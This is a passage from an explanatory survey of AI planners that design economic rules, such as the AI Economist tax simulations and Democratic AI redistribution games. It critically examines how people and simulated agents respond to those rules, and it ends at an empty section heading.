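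Other evidence suggests that rough estimates can be useful. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet in simulations of the income rule, a robust version based on those guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement achieved with the measured costs. Excluding the more manipulable half of the behaviours did even better, with a predicted error of $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the full method and $3.88 for the standard rule. For intelligence, neither shortcut improved on the standard rule, and the full method barely did.

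The 23% figure may overstate the loss from disclosure in a typical case. The researchers favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, which made sense for comparing the methods but tends to select characteristics whose standard rules are easy to game. The predictions were also weak from the start, with phone use explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence.

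One of the researchers' own checks also casts doubt on their estimate of how much accuracy is lost when a rule is disclosed. Some participants had earlier been rewarded for the same behaviours that the tested rules used, so they may have had practice at changing them. When these participants were excluded, disclosure no longer raised the error of either rule. The robust rule had an error of $4.11 when disclosed and $4.41 when secret, and the standard rule had errors of $4.68 and $5.12, although the figures for the secret versions are much less precise. The robust rule was still more accurate than the standard rule when both were disclosed.

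### What the linear model leaves out

The formula x + C⁻¹β assumes that doubling a reward doubles the response. This was roughly true in Kenya, except that people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. The formula also assumes that each extra action is harder than the last, but one of the online workers thought of a way around this. If a call costs 4 cents a minute and the reward is 2 cents a second, a participant can phone a friend and leave the line open all day, and the last hour costs no more than the first. The experiment's 1,000-shilling cap limited the earnings from such a trick, but a lender's losses may be uncapped.

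The researchers also set the effects of rewarding one behaviour on other behaviours to zero, because they could not estimate most of them precisely. But at least one effect was clear. Rewarding missed incoming calls led people to send about four more texts for each cent of reward, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. A rule that used both behaviours would therefore be based on a wrong estimate of how people change at least one of them.

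In the model, natural behaviour, x, is fixed, so people return to it as soon as the reward ends. The researchers estimated x from control weeks, many of which followed weeks with rewards. If a week of paid texting had left some people in the habit of texting more, the estimate of x would have included that habit. The Haifa parents, who kept arriving late after the fine ended, would not fit the model.

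Each challenge lasted less than a week, so the estimates describe what people can do in a few days with clear instructions. Borrowers have months to experiment, share tips or install an app that sends texts for them. C is meant to be the deep parameter, but it would change if phone companies cut the price of calls or someone found an easier way to game the rule. A rule designed around the old C might then no longer be robust.

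The basic model also assumes that people know the weights exactly and care only about their average payment. Björkegren and colleagues show how to relax these assumptions. If people dislike risk, uncertainty about the weights makes gaming less attractive, so a planner could discourage it by keeping the rule vague. But then people would not know how the planner was judging them, which defeats the purpose of disclosure.

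Finally, the model treats the characteristic being predicted as fixed. This is reasonable for an intelligence score measured before the experiment, but less so for creditworthiness. A borrower who pays off a card to improve a credit score may really become less likely to default. A planner who wants to encourage such changes might give more weight to behaviours that people can change, while one who only wants to predict fixed characteristics accurately would usually give them less.

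### Players who train an AI to be fair

People may also act strategically before a rule exists to game. Designers who train a behavioural clone assume the recordings show how people would have behaved anyway. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool tested this assumption in five experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024).

Participants in one study played the ultimatum game, in which rejecting a proposed split of money leaves both players with nothing. They decided whether to accept proposals from other people or from an AI. The experimenters told some of them that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals, and told the others nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, although each rejection cost them money.

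People who reject unfair offers more often while training an AI could be investing in better offers later. If a player rejects $2 today and the AI learns to offer $4 instead, the player loses $2 now but gains an extra $2 in each later game against that AI, or $4 over two games. But people also rejected unfair offers more often when they would never meet the AI they were training, so some of them seem to have given up money to make it fairer to strangers. Telling people about the training may also remind them that someone is observing their choices, which could make them act more on principle even if they don't intend to teach the AI anything.

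The experimenters later invited participants to play again and told them that their decisions would not train an AI this time. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman, Ho and Kool interpret this as a habit, which would make it a carry-over from the data collection itself. As with the spillovers between public goods games, the behaviour alone does not establish the cause. Participants may have come to see low offers as less acceptable, wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or doubted that the training had stopped.

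A designer would find this effect hard to notice. A clone trained on these decisions could perfectly predict other decisions from the same sessions, because those players also believed they were training an AI. The error would appear only when the clone was used to simulate people who didn't believe this.

Suppose people normally accept $3 out of $10 in 80% of cases, but in only 60% when they think they are training an AI, and that everyone always accepts $5. An AI designed to keep as much as possible would earn an average of $5.60 by offering $3 and $5 by offering $5. If it learned from people who knew they were training it, it would expect only $4.20 from the $3 offer, so it would offer $5. Its owner would earn 60 cents less per game on average because the AI's model of people was inaccurate, while the people it dealt with would get the fairer offers that its trainers wanted.

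Whether the data count as biased depends on what the designer wanted to learn. They are wrong as a forecast of what people will accept, but they may be better evidence than ordinary behaviour of how people think an AI should treat them. A planner that uses one set of recordings for both purposes will confuse what people will accept with how they think they should be treated.

### A seller who learns from its buyers

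Auction theorists have studied the self-interested version of this problem. Many sellers use past bids to set a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept. Bidding what the item is worth is then no longer always best, even when the winner pays only the second-highest bid.

The simplest case has one buyer, so the reserve is a take-it-or-leave-it price. Suppose an item is worth $9 to the buyer in each of two rounds. The seller first asks $5. If the buyer accepts, the seller concludes that the buyer values the item highly and asks $8 in the second round. If the buyer refuses, the seller asks $3 in the second round.

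| Buyer's choice in round 1 | Buyer's gain, round 1 | Buyer's gain, round 2 | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $5 | $4 | $1 | $13 |
| Refuse $5 | $0 | $6 | $3 |

A buyer who does not know that the seller is learning accepts the first offer of $5, and the seller earns $13 over the two rounds. A buyer who does know refuses that offer and gains $6 instead of $5. The refusal makes the item appear to be worth less than $5 to this buyer, and the seller earns only $3. If the seller had committed to asking $5 in both rounds, it would have earned $10.

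The result depends on the buyer's patience. If a dollar in the second round is worth less than 80 cents to the buyer today, accepting becomes the better choice. Kareem Amin, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Umar Syed proved a general version in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013). They defined the seller's loss as the gap between its revenue and what it would earn from a buyer who always answered truthfully. The seller can make its average loss per round shrink towards zero if the buyer values future gains less than present ones. No learning algorithm can achieve this when the buyer is perfectly patient, and the total loss can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

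One of their algorithms starts with a high price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and never raises it, so accepting never leads to a higher price. Refusing still brings the price down, but only a little each time, and the buyer goes without the item in the meantime. The seller learns less than it otherwise could, but it can trust the buyer's answers.

A seller with many bidders can also set each bidder's reserve price using only the other bidders' bids, which removes the direct gain from bidding low. An AI planner that learns from thousands of people gets a similar effect without any special design, because no single person can expect to change the rule much. Unless people coordinate, they have almost no self-interested reason to distort the data. But these remedies work only on people who distort the data for their own benefit, and some of the players in the ultimatum game had nothing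 to gain from the AI they were training.

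## The AI Economist: taxes designed on self-interested simulated workers

The AI Economist, a system from Salesforce Research and the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes, designs income taxes without using recordings of people, who might have behaved differently while being recorded. Most tax models take people's likely responses from earlier research, according to Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices*. The AI Economist instead uses simulated workers who care only about their own coins and effort and learn by trial and error how to respond to each tax.

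### The simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) placed four simulated workers on a 25-by-25 grid. The workers move around collecting wood and stone, and can build a house from one unit of each. A house earns 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins, depending on the worker's building skill. Workers can also trade wood and stone for coins. A game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

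Each worker tries to maximise

utility = (C^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 − L

where C is the worker's coins after tax and L is the labour done so far. Each step or act of gathering costs 0.21 units of labour, and building a house costs 2.1. The exponent makes each extra coin worth less than the last. Suppose a worker has 500 coins, holds the materials for a house and would earn 11.3 coins for it. Those coins add about 2.7 to utility, more than the 2.1 of labour, so the worker builds. Under a 50% tax, the worker pays 5.65 coins and gets a quarter of that back, because the planner shares the revenue equally among the four. The remaining 7.1 coins are worth only 1.7, and the worker does better to stop.

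The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, copied from the US federal schedule at a scale of one coin to $1,000. Its goal is to maximise equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and for N workers

equality = 1 − (sum of the gaps between every pair of workers) / ((N − 1) × total coins)

Equality is 1 if every worker has the same number of coins and 0 if one worker has them all. If four workers end with 100, 100, 200 and 600 coins, equality is 0.47 and the product of equality and total coins is 467. If a tax changes these amounts to 150, 150, 220 and 380, the total falls from 1,000 to 900 coins, but equality rises to 0.72 and the product to 647. This objective ignores effort, so a tax that made everyone work twice as hard for the same coins would score the same.

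### Two learning loops

The system uses reinforcement learning at two levels. In the inner loop, workers try actions and do more of whatever raises their utility under the current tax. In the outer loop, the planner tries tax rates and moves towards those that raise its objective. The planner observes workers' coins and the state of the market, but not their skills.

Both loops run at the same time, which makes training unstable. High taxes early on can teach workers that work never pays, so they stop, and the planner then learns from workers who don't yet know how to earn a living. In the version that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) published in *Science Advances*, workers therefore first trained for 50 million steps without taxes. The planner then set largely random rates, under a cap that rose gradually, so that workers could learn to respond to many tax schedules. It began to optimise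 about 30 million steps later. When it started optimising too early, it failed to improve.

Each worker's network receives the current tax rates as an input, unlike a behavioural clone. The planner can therefore evaluate a tax schedule by how workers behave under it, and it searches for the performatively optimal schedule rather than one that is only stable.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues state in both a 2021 preprint and the 2022 article that the framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because workers adapt along with the policy. This is true of the simulated workers, whose preferences are fixed. Applied to real people, the framework repeats the deep-parameter approach with reinforcement learning in place of equations, and it depends on having the right preferences. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the labour costs and the curvature of the utility function until simulated incomes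 under the federal schedule roughly matched American incomes in 2018, rather than estimating preferences from people's choices. Many other combinations of skills and preferences could fit the same incomes but imply different responses to a new tax.

### Results in the simulation

The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate at each income level in an economy where everyone makes a single decision about how much to work:

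rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

G is the weight the planner gives to people above that income, and α describes the shape of the income distribution. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep rises by 1%. In a simple simulated economy of this kind with 100 workers, the AI planner found nearly the same rates as the formula, which suggests the learning method works.

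In the building game, the 2020 planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, the next best option, on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. The 2022 article reports these gains over the Saez formula on its main map:

| Planner's objective | Four workers | Ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
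| Average utility, weighted towards low earners | 8% | 2% |

The AI planner also did better than the free market and the federal schedule on every map, though on one map its lead over the federal schedule in equality times productivity could have been due to chance.

The Saez formula did less well in this game because workers affect one another. When the tax on the second-highest bracket rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although their own incomes were far below that bracket. A standard regression of incomes on tax rates gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula produced the best results when Zheng and colleagues set the elasticity to about 3. If G is 0.2 and α is 1.5, an elasticity of 0.87 implies a tax rate of 38%, and an elasticity of 3 implies 15%. The 2020 comparison used a regression estimate instead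 of the best-performing elasticity used in 2022, so part of the earlier 16% lead may have come from testing against a weaker version of the formula.

The winning tax schedules were unusual. In the four-worker game, the 2022 planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just above and below. Repeated training runs in one setting produced similar schedules, but changing the map, the number of workers or the objective produced quite different ones, so a schedule fitted to one economy may not suit a slightly different one. Tacchetti and colleagues add that the original study's plan taxed every income level at more than 50%, which few governments would consider.

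### Moving income between tax years

The most skilled simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income. This lowers their total tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 70. If the rates are swapped, the worker with steady earnings pays 40 and the other still pays 70. Accordingly, Zheng and colleagues saw no such avoidance under the federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

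The workers' tax avoidance is adaptation in the strict sense, since their goals never changed. Nobody programmed it, and the planner could take it into account before fixing its rates. The AI planner lost more revenue as avoidance increased, but still collected the most overall.

The planner can account only for the ways of escaping tax that the simulation allows. Workers cannot hide income, for example, so the simulation contains no tax evasion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on workers responding only through the modelled actions. Real taxpayers can also emigrate, set up a company or lobby for an exemption.

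### Experiments with human participants

The 2020 version also tested taxes on people. Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and used practice sessions without tax information to build a pool of about 300 who knew the game. In each main session, a group of four played four five-minute games in random order, one with no tax and one each under the federal, Saez and AI-designed schedules. Participants were paid $5 plus a bonus of 6 cents per unit of utility, averaging $11.26 for about half an hour.

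Unlike the simulation, the game people played had no trading, because none of the interfaces the researchers tried was usable enough. Walking and gathering took no labour, while building required 50% more than in the simulation. People were also less productive than the simulated workers, so the researchers cut the income limits of the tax brackets to a third.

The AI tax also differed between the simulation and the human experiment. In the simulation, the planner could change its rates every tax year, but the human players faced one fixed schedule, which the researchers called "Camelback" after its shape. Camelback had been competitive with the Saez schedule in simulated games, so the human experiment did not test the planner that had won by 16%. The researchers mention that planners with more random rates transferred less well. If they learned this from games with people, they had already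 selected Camelback partly for how well it worked on people.

They ran two batches of games and reported a different measure for each. In the table, "better" means the AI schedule had a statistically significant advantage.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Games analysed | 51 of 57 | 60 of 68 |
| Measure | Equality × productivity | Utility, weighted towards the poorest |
| AI schedule against no tax | Better | Better |
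| AI schedule against US federal | No clear difference | Better |
| AI schedule against Saez | No clear difference | Better |

Zheng and colleagues called these results encouraging. Five years later, Tacchetti and colleagues, who include Parkes, described them in a footnote as "somewhat equivocal" and noted that only an earlier version of the paper contained them. The 2021 preprint already omitted the human games. ZDNet's *Salesforce's AI Economist research wants to explore the equilibrium* reports that the games had added noise because people behaved inconsistently.

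"Equivocal" seems the fairer word. The planner was trained to maximise equality times productivity, and on that measure the AI schedule clearly beat only the no-tax schedule. Its wider success was on a measure it had not been trained for, and neither batch confirms the other's result. The first batch had only about 13 games per schedule and large differences between games, so a real advantage or disadvantage against Saez could have gone unnoticed. The analysis of that batch also treated each participant as a separate observation, although all four players in a game share the same equality and productivity. This made the advantage over no tax look more certain than it was. The second batch avoided the problem by comparing whole groups.

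The researchers also dropped the 14 games in which the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total. They had good reason to suspect lost connections and idle players in those games. But a tax that discourages work would also lower the total, so the filter could have removed some of the worst results of whichever tax schedule discouraged work most.

### How people differed from the simulated workers

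Some participants blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners. The simulated workers had learned not to do this, because they could profit from trading with the others. Zheng and colleagues attribute the blocking partly to the lack of trading and partly to a common intuition that controlling resources must be profitable. Training simulated workers without a market would have helped to separate these two explanations, since any blocking they learned could not come from human intuition.

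Participants also often ended with lower utility than the simulated workers, even though the screen showed them how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax year and roughly what a rational worker would do. Zheng and colleagues found that showing the number of profitable houses made the results less variable. An exit survey asked participants whether they had built more houses than recommended.

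The payments also made participants more like the simulated workers. Their bonus was proportional to utility, so the experimenters had largely set their goal, and labour reduced their pay instead of tiring them. The experiment could therefore show whether people pursue a given goal as well as the simulated workers do, but not whether real taxpayers have that goal. A tax year lasted 30 seconds, so participants had little time to discover the income shifting that the simulated workers had learned over hundreds of millions of steps.

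### Habits, norms and errors

Zheng and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume rational workers because taxes involve high stakes and people face them repeatedly. They accept that the assumption is less suitable where psychology matters more, and say that their results are not ready for use in real policy. Repetition probably helps people find loopholes, but lateness at the Haifa day-care centres also grew with repetition, when a simple response to price would have reduced it.

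Simulated workers of this kind also could not reproduce the lasting rise in wage demands in the Zurich minimum-wage experiment, because their preferences include no notion of a fair wage that a rule could change. A planner that tested a temporary tax on such workers would find no lasting effect on what they want, because the model cannot produce one.

The simulated workers also learn unrealistically, because they all share a single network and a trick that one discovers is immediately available to the others. Real people differ in how easily they can game a rule, as the Kenyan phone experiment showed. The results describe behaviour after training has finished, so they can't be used to predict the first years of a new tax, when some people have worked out how to avoid it and others have not.

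### Planners that infer hidden traits

Some designers have modelled taxpayers differently, for instance by imitating recorded players or, as in *TaxAgent* (2025), by using language models. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps simulated workers, but its planner infers their hidden traits, such as skills and preferences, while it designs the rule.

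Their system has three networks. The first estimates each worker's traits from the record of a complete game. The second uses those estimates to predict what will happen next under a given rule. The full record isn't available during a game, so the third learns to make the same estimates from the moves so far. The planner can then train on predicted games, so it needs fewer real ones.

In the AI Economist's building game, this planner achieved about the same productivity as a standard reinforcement learning planner, with more equality. The method also did well at organising teams and choosing sites for public facilities. In a facility test with 32 simulated residents, it needed about 22% fewer training steps than the standard planner to reach a set score, but its final score was only slightly higher, at 6.62 against 6.55. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on simulated agents.

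Inferring traits could reduce extrapolation error. If two workers earn the same income, one through skill and the other through long hours, a new tax may affect them differently, and a planner that can tell them apart should predict the difference better. But good predictions do not prove that the inferred traits are right. In the team task, the first network did not fully learn the traits because it could easily predict the later stages of a game without them. It identified the traits more accurately when Zhang and colleagues trained it only on the opening positions, which gave few other clues.

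The method also assumes that each agent's traits stay fixed. If a fine weakened parents' sense of obligation, such a planner might infer the new attitude from their later behaviour, but it could not have predicted the change before introducing the fine.

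## Democratic AI: a redistribution rule trained on imitated players

The AI Economist's planner trained only on self-interested simulated workers, so its trials with people could not show whether a planner trained on human data would have done better. To test this, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained one planner on behavioural clones and another on simulated players who pursue their own earnings, then had real people play under both rules and vote. Their paper, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, calls the method Democratic AI because the planner's goal is to win votes.

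### Unequal players and three ordinary rules

The game is the ten-round public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, except that players can start with different amounts. One player gets 10 coins in every round. The other three all get the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

The planner's rivals were three simple rules. Equal sharing, which Koster and colleagues call "strict egalitarian", splits the fund four ways. Proportional sharing ("libertarian") returns 1.6 times each player's own contribution. Relative sharing ("liberal egalitarian") divides the fund according to the fraction of their coins that players give, so 2 coins out of 4 count as much as 5 out of 10:

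payout = 1.6 × C × ρ / P

Here C is the group's total contribution, ρ is the fraction of their endowment the player gave, and P is the sum of all four players' fractions. If the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, and the rich player gives all 10 while the others give 2 each, the fund holds 16 coins and grows to 25.6.

| Rule | Payout to the rich player | Payout to each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
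| Equal sharing | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Proportional sharing | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| Relative sharing | 10.2 | 5.1 |

In the first experiment, with 756 players, contributions fell under equal sharing and rose under proportional sharing. Everyone played the equal-sharing games first, as practice, so inexperience could have affected those results, but a later experiment that varied the order of the rules produced nearly the same pattern.

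Under relative sharing, players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to give more, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others were poorer. This may be because all four players get the same payout if everyone gives everything. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, that payout is 8.8 coins, so the rich player would do better to keep the 10. With endowments of 10, 6, 6 and 6, it is 11.2, so the rich player gains by contributing. A rule designed to win the poorer players' votes therefore has to avoid discouraging the rich player from contributing.

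### Training a planner to win votes

The clones learned from about 4,800 pilot games. Some used earlier versions of the AI-designed rule, so the training data included people's responses to rules of that kind.

Each clone also needed a way to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of people's votes was their payout relative to their endowment, and Koster and colleagues turned this into a formula:

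probability of voting for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

Here d is the player's total payout under rule A minus the total under rule B, divided by the player's endowment per round. If a player with 4 coins a round gets 4 more coins over the whole game under A than under B, d is 1 and the clone votes for A 80% of the time. A player with 10 coins a round would need 10 more coins to reach the same 80%.

To choose an opponent for the planner, the researchers blended the three ordinary rules in different proportions and had the clones vote between the blends. Pure relative sharing beat every other blend, so the planner trained against it. The planner received only the current round's endowments and contributions, so it could not penalise a player for behaviour in earlier rounds, and the researchers could draw the finished rule as a simple chart.

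The rule Democratic AI found resembles relative sharing with a penalty. It pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but returns almost nothing to those who contribute less than about half. Tacchetti and colleagues report that when everyone had 10 coins, the rule paid generous contributors more than proportional sharing would. They think this helped people discover sooner that contributing pays. Proportional sharing already makes full contribution the best choice for a player who knows the rule, so the extra reward would be useful only because people have to learn this.

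### How people voted

New participants played ten practice rounds with equal sharing, then ten rounds under each of two "referees", A and B, and voted for one of them. They then played four more paid rounds. The chance of getting referee A in these rounds equalled A's share of the group's votes, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically.

The AI-designed rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal sharing, 60.8% against proportional sharing and 54.5% against relative sharing. The next table breaks the results down by endowment, with the clones' predictions in brackets.

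| Coins for each of the other three players | Votes against equal sharing | Against proportional sharing | Against relative sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% (60.5%) | 62.2% (60.6%) | 43.5% (51.3%) |
| 4 | 70.3% (61.7%) | 66.7% (54.6%) | 51.8% (51.0%) |
| 6 | 62.8% (64.4%) | 58.3% (53.0%) | 58.2% (51.6%) |
| 8 | 68.8% (64.2%) | 57.5% (52.3%) | 51.1% (51.5%) |
| 10 | 70.7% (67.5%) | 59.8% (52.1%) | 64.5% (51.9%) |

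The clones predicted the winner in 14 of the 15 contests but predicted the margin much less well. Against relative sharing, they always predicted a vote share of 51% or 52% for the AI-designed rule, while the real share ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. Some of that spread is noise, since proportional and relative sharing are the same rule when all players have 10 coins, yet the AI-designed rule did almost five points better against one than the other. Part of the error may also come from the voting formula, because people voted for the AI-designed rule over these two rules more often than their payouts explained.

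In the two most unequal conditions combined, the AI-designed rule won 47.4% of the votes against relative sharing. Koster and colleagues report no reliable difference there, but they tested only whether the AI-designed rule was more popular, so they could not have shown that it was less popular. Its 43.5% vote share in the most unequal condition suggests that it may have been less popular there.

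The practice rounds could also have helped the AI-designed rule, because participants had just played under equal sharing, where contributions tend to fall. To check this, the researchers added a block of proportional sharing after the practice, and participants still preferred the AI-designed rule in the conditions tested. The researchers did not vary the display, which presented each referee's decision as a change to an equal split.

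The AI-designed rule also won more votes than human referees did. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the AI-designed rule won 62.4% of votes. The human referees based payouts less on what players had contributed than the AI-designed rule did, and rewarded the poorer players too little for giving most of their coins.

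### The planner trained on rational players

The second planner had the same design and the same goal, but it trained on players who adjust their contributions to earn more. Each of these rational players has a number g, which Koster and colleagues call generosity, and contributes

c = endowment / (1 + e^(−g))

Generosity starts at a random value around 0, which corresponds to giving half. After each round, the player updates it:

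new g = g + α × (slope of the player's own earnings with respect to g)

The learning rate α varies between players. Each player knows the sharing rule exactly and assumes that the others will keep giving the same amounts.

For example, a player with 10 coins, a generosity (g) of 0 and an α of 1 gives 5 coins at first. Under equal sharing, the player loses 0.6 coins for each further coin given. At g = 0, contributions rise by 2.5 coins per unit of g, so the slope of the player's payoff with respect to g is −0.6 × 2.5 = −1.5. Generosity falls to −1.5, and the player gives 1.8 coins in the next round. Under proportional sharing, the player gains 0.6 coins for each further coin given, and the next contribution rises to 8.2 coins.

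These players therefore adapted to the rule as they played, as the AI Economist's simulated workers did. Koster and colleagues let them vote by the same formula as the clones so as not to put them at a disadvantage. This makes the comparison between the two planners cleaner, because their training differed only in how the simulated players contributed.

Of the 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2% preferred the one trained on clones to the one trained on rational players. When endowments were unequal, the rule trained on rational players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes, and little to the rich one. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and even the poorer players ended up worse off than under the rule trained on clones.

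Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 and the poorer players give everything. If the rich player gives everything too, the fund grows to 35.2 coins, and an equal split gives each player 8.8. If the rich player gives nothing, the fund grows to only 19.2, so the three poorer players get 6.4 each even if the rule gives them all of it.

With equal endowments, the two rules worked almost identically, and the one trained on clones got 47.9% of the votes. Koster and colleagues conclude that rational models may describe people well when everyone starts with the same amount. The rule trained on clones did best at moderate inequality, with 66.7% of the votes when the other players had 6 coins and 64.5% when they had 8. It got only 55.4% when they had 2 coins and 51.4% when they had 4. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 40 groups, so the pattern is uncertain.

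### Why the rational model failed

Even a selfish player would stop contributing to a fund that pays almost nothing back, so the planner's failure doesn't show that real people are less selfish than the simulated ones. A planner that correctly predicted how selfish players respond could have kept the rich player contributing by returning 11 coins for a contribution of 10. In the example above, this would leave 24.2 coins for the other three, or about 8.1 each, which is more than the 6.4 they get without the rich player.

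One possible explanation is how the simulated players learned. They considered only small changes to what they were already giving, and a planner can exploit this. For example, a rule might pay the rich player nothing for the first 4 coins given and 1.2 coins for each one after that. A simulated player who starts by giving 5 earns slightly more with each extra coin and ends up giving all 10, for a payout of 7.2. The player would have had 10 coins by giving nothing, but never tries it. A real person might try it in the second round. The planner may have found a less obvious trap of this kind, in which case the problem lay in how the simulated players searched and had little to do with their motives. Retraining the planner with players who sometimes try large changes would test this.

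*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a planner can do without human data in some cases. Its planner learned from simulated players, who took ten small learning steps to improve their own earnings under a fixed rule. The planner then adjusted the rule to raise average earnings over all ten steps. In games with 236 groups of people, the finished rule led to higher earnings than equal, proportional, relative or random sharing, as it had in simulation.

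That planner may have succeeded because its goal was total earnings. The richest player held 45% of the coins, so a rule that drove this player away would have scored badly. There is more reason to risk this when the goal is to win votes. The evidence is also weaker than the number of groups suggests. When participants dropped out, random choices replaced theirs, and Balaguer and colleagues removed 39% of all responses for this reason. So the people who stayed were often playing with partners who contributed at random.

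The failure of the rule trained on rational players looks like extrapolation error, because the human model was wrong even about people who had just encountered the rule. The rich players changed their contributions over the rounds, but a fixed response function predicts this when contributing stops being profitable. They may also have been annoyed at the unfairness, and a clone could capture that too if the recordings included enough badly treated players. The result can be explained without assuming that the rule changed what anyone wanted.

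The clones' success is equally limited evidence that people stay the same. The clones matched people's responses well enough for ten rounds, under a rule whose earlier versions were already in the training data. The experiment did not test whether people would find ways around the penalty for low contributions in the hundredth round, or whether they would give more or less after the rule was gone. The published data would allow one small test of whether a rule's effects carry over. Players have no information about the new rule in their first round under a new referee, so any difference between groups that had just played under different rules would have to come from those earlier rules.

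Participants learned each rule only from their payouts, and Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes behave differently when they are told about a choice than when they learn about it from experience. A government would have to publish its tax schedule, and a rich player who read about the penalty in advance might give half from the start or might object to the penalty on principle.

### HCMD-zero: redesigning the rule as people respond

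Balaguer and colleagues criticise the original method for assuming that people's strategies do not depend on the rule, so that designers can model them just once. This is a little unfair, since the pilot data covered several versions of the rule. But the original researchers also relied on human-designed rules, both to collect data and as the planner's opponent. HCMD-zero begins with a random rule and does not require human-designed rules for either purpose.

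In each cycle, groups of four play two games and vote for the one they prefer. Both games use the same redistribution rule, though the participants don't know this. The games still turn out differently because people don't play the same way twice, and the votes show which outcomes they prefer. One network learns from these records to predict contributions and another learns to predict votes, so nobody has to write a voting formula. The rule then competes against a copy of itself for the votes of the newest simulated players, and the next participants play under the improved version.

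Each cycle used between 42 and 101 groups. The researchers kept revisions small by updating the planner only 2,000 times in each cycle except the last, which had 10,000 updates. To decide when to stop, they held a tournament among all versions so far, with the newest clones as voters. By the seventh cycle, new versions had almost stopped gaining votes over old ones.

The final rule again looked like relative sharing with harsh treatment of rich players who give little. It won 54.3% of the votes against relative sharing, almost the same as the original rule's 54.5%. The two searches had very different starting points but arrived at similar rules, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the starting point. However, they used the same game and similar networks, so they could share the same weaknesses.

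### A good rule or only a stable one?

HCMD-zero's clones change their contributions when the rule changes, which gives it an advantage over the plain retraining that dropped a worthwhile subsidy in the earlier example. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study the general strategy of fitting a model of people's responses and then optimising as if it were correct. They show that this can work far better than methods without such a model, even when the model is somewhat wrong, as long as the error isn't too large.

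A search of this kind can still settle on a rule that is far from the best. In the subsidy example, contributions were 4 + 2s, and welfare was contributions minus 0.5s². Suppose that contributions also jump by 4 once the subsidy reaches 3, because giving then becomes customary. Welfare at a subsidy of 3 would then be 9.5, but clones trained on subsidies between 0 and 2 would predict contributions of 10 and welfare of only 5.5. The planner would stay at a subsidy of 2, where welfare is 6. New recordings at that subsidy would match the clones' predictions, so the search would appear to have converged.

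The theory of learning from fitted models has the same limit. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) guarantees results nearly as good as those of any policy that leads to situations and actions similar to the ones in the data, provided a good model of the data exists, but the guarantee doesn't extend to policies that lead elsewhere. All of HCMD-zero's data come from play under the rules the planner happened to try, and the convergence test relied on clones trained on those data. A stronger test of stability would be to train new clones on data from people playing under the final rule and check whether training the planner with these clones still changes the rule.

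Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting from a rule that is optimal for rational players, which might save several cycles. The experiment with rational players gives a reason for caution, because if the starting rule drives rich players away, the first recordings will contain few examples of them contributing. The clones will then have little basis for predicting what would bring rich players back.

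Another option is to do without clones. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) does this for prediction models by comparing slightly different versions in use, much as Chen and Huang's algorithm does for policies. Its guarantee is also local, since it converges to a point where no small change is expected to bring an improvement. Using the method for a sharing rule would take many votes. Telling a 52% vote share from an even split, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 4,900 independent votes, which is about three times the number of people who took part in all of HCMD-zero's cycles. The votes within a group are also not independent.

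More cycles would not reveal slow changes in behaviour either, because each cycle records only people's first two games under a rule, a total of 20 rounds. If players typically needed 30 rounds to find the smallest contribution that escapes the penalty, the clones would never learn to do it, and the planner would keep improving the rule for beginners. Recordings of longer play, such as those Koster and colleagues collected in their shared-pool games, could include that kind of learning.

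## An AI planner for a shared resource, tested over repeated games

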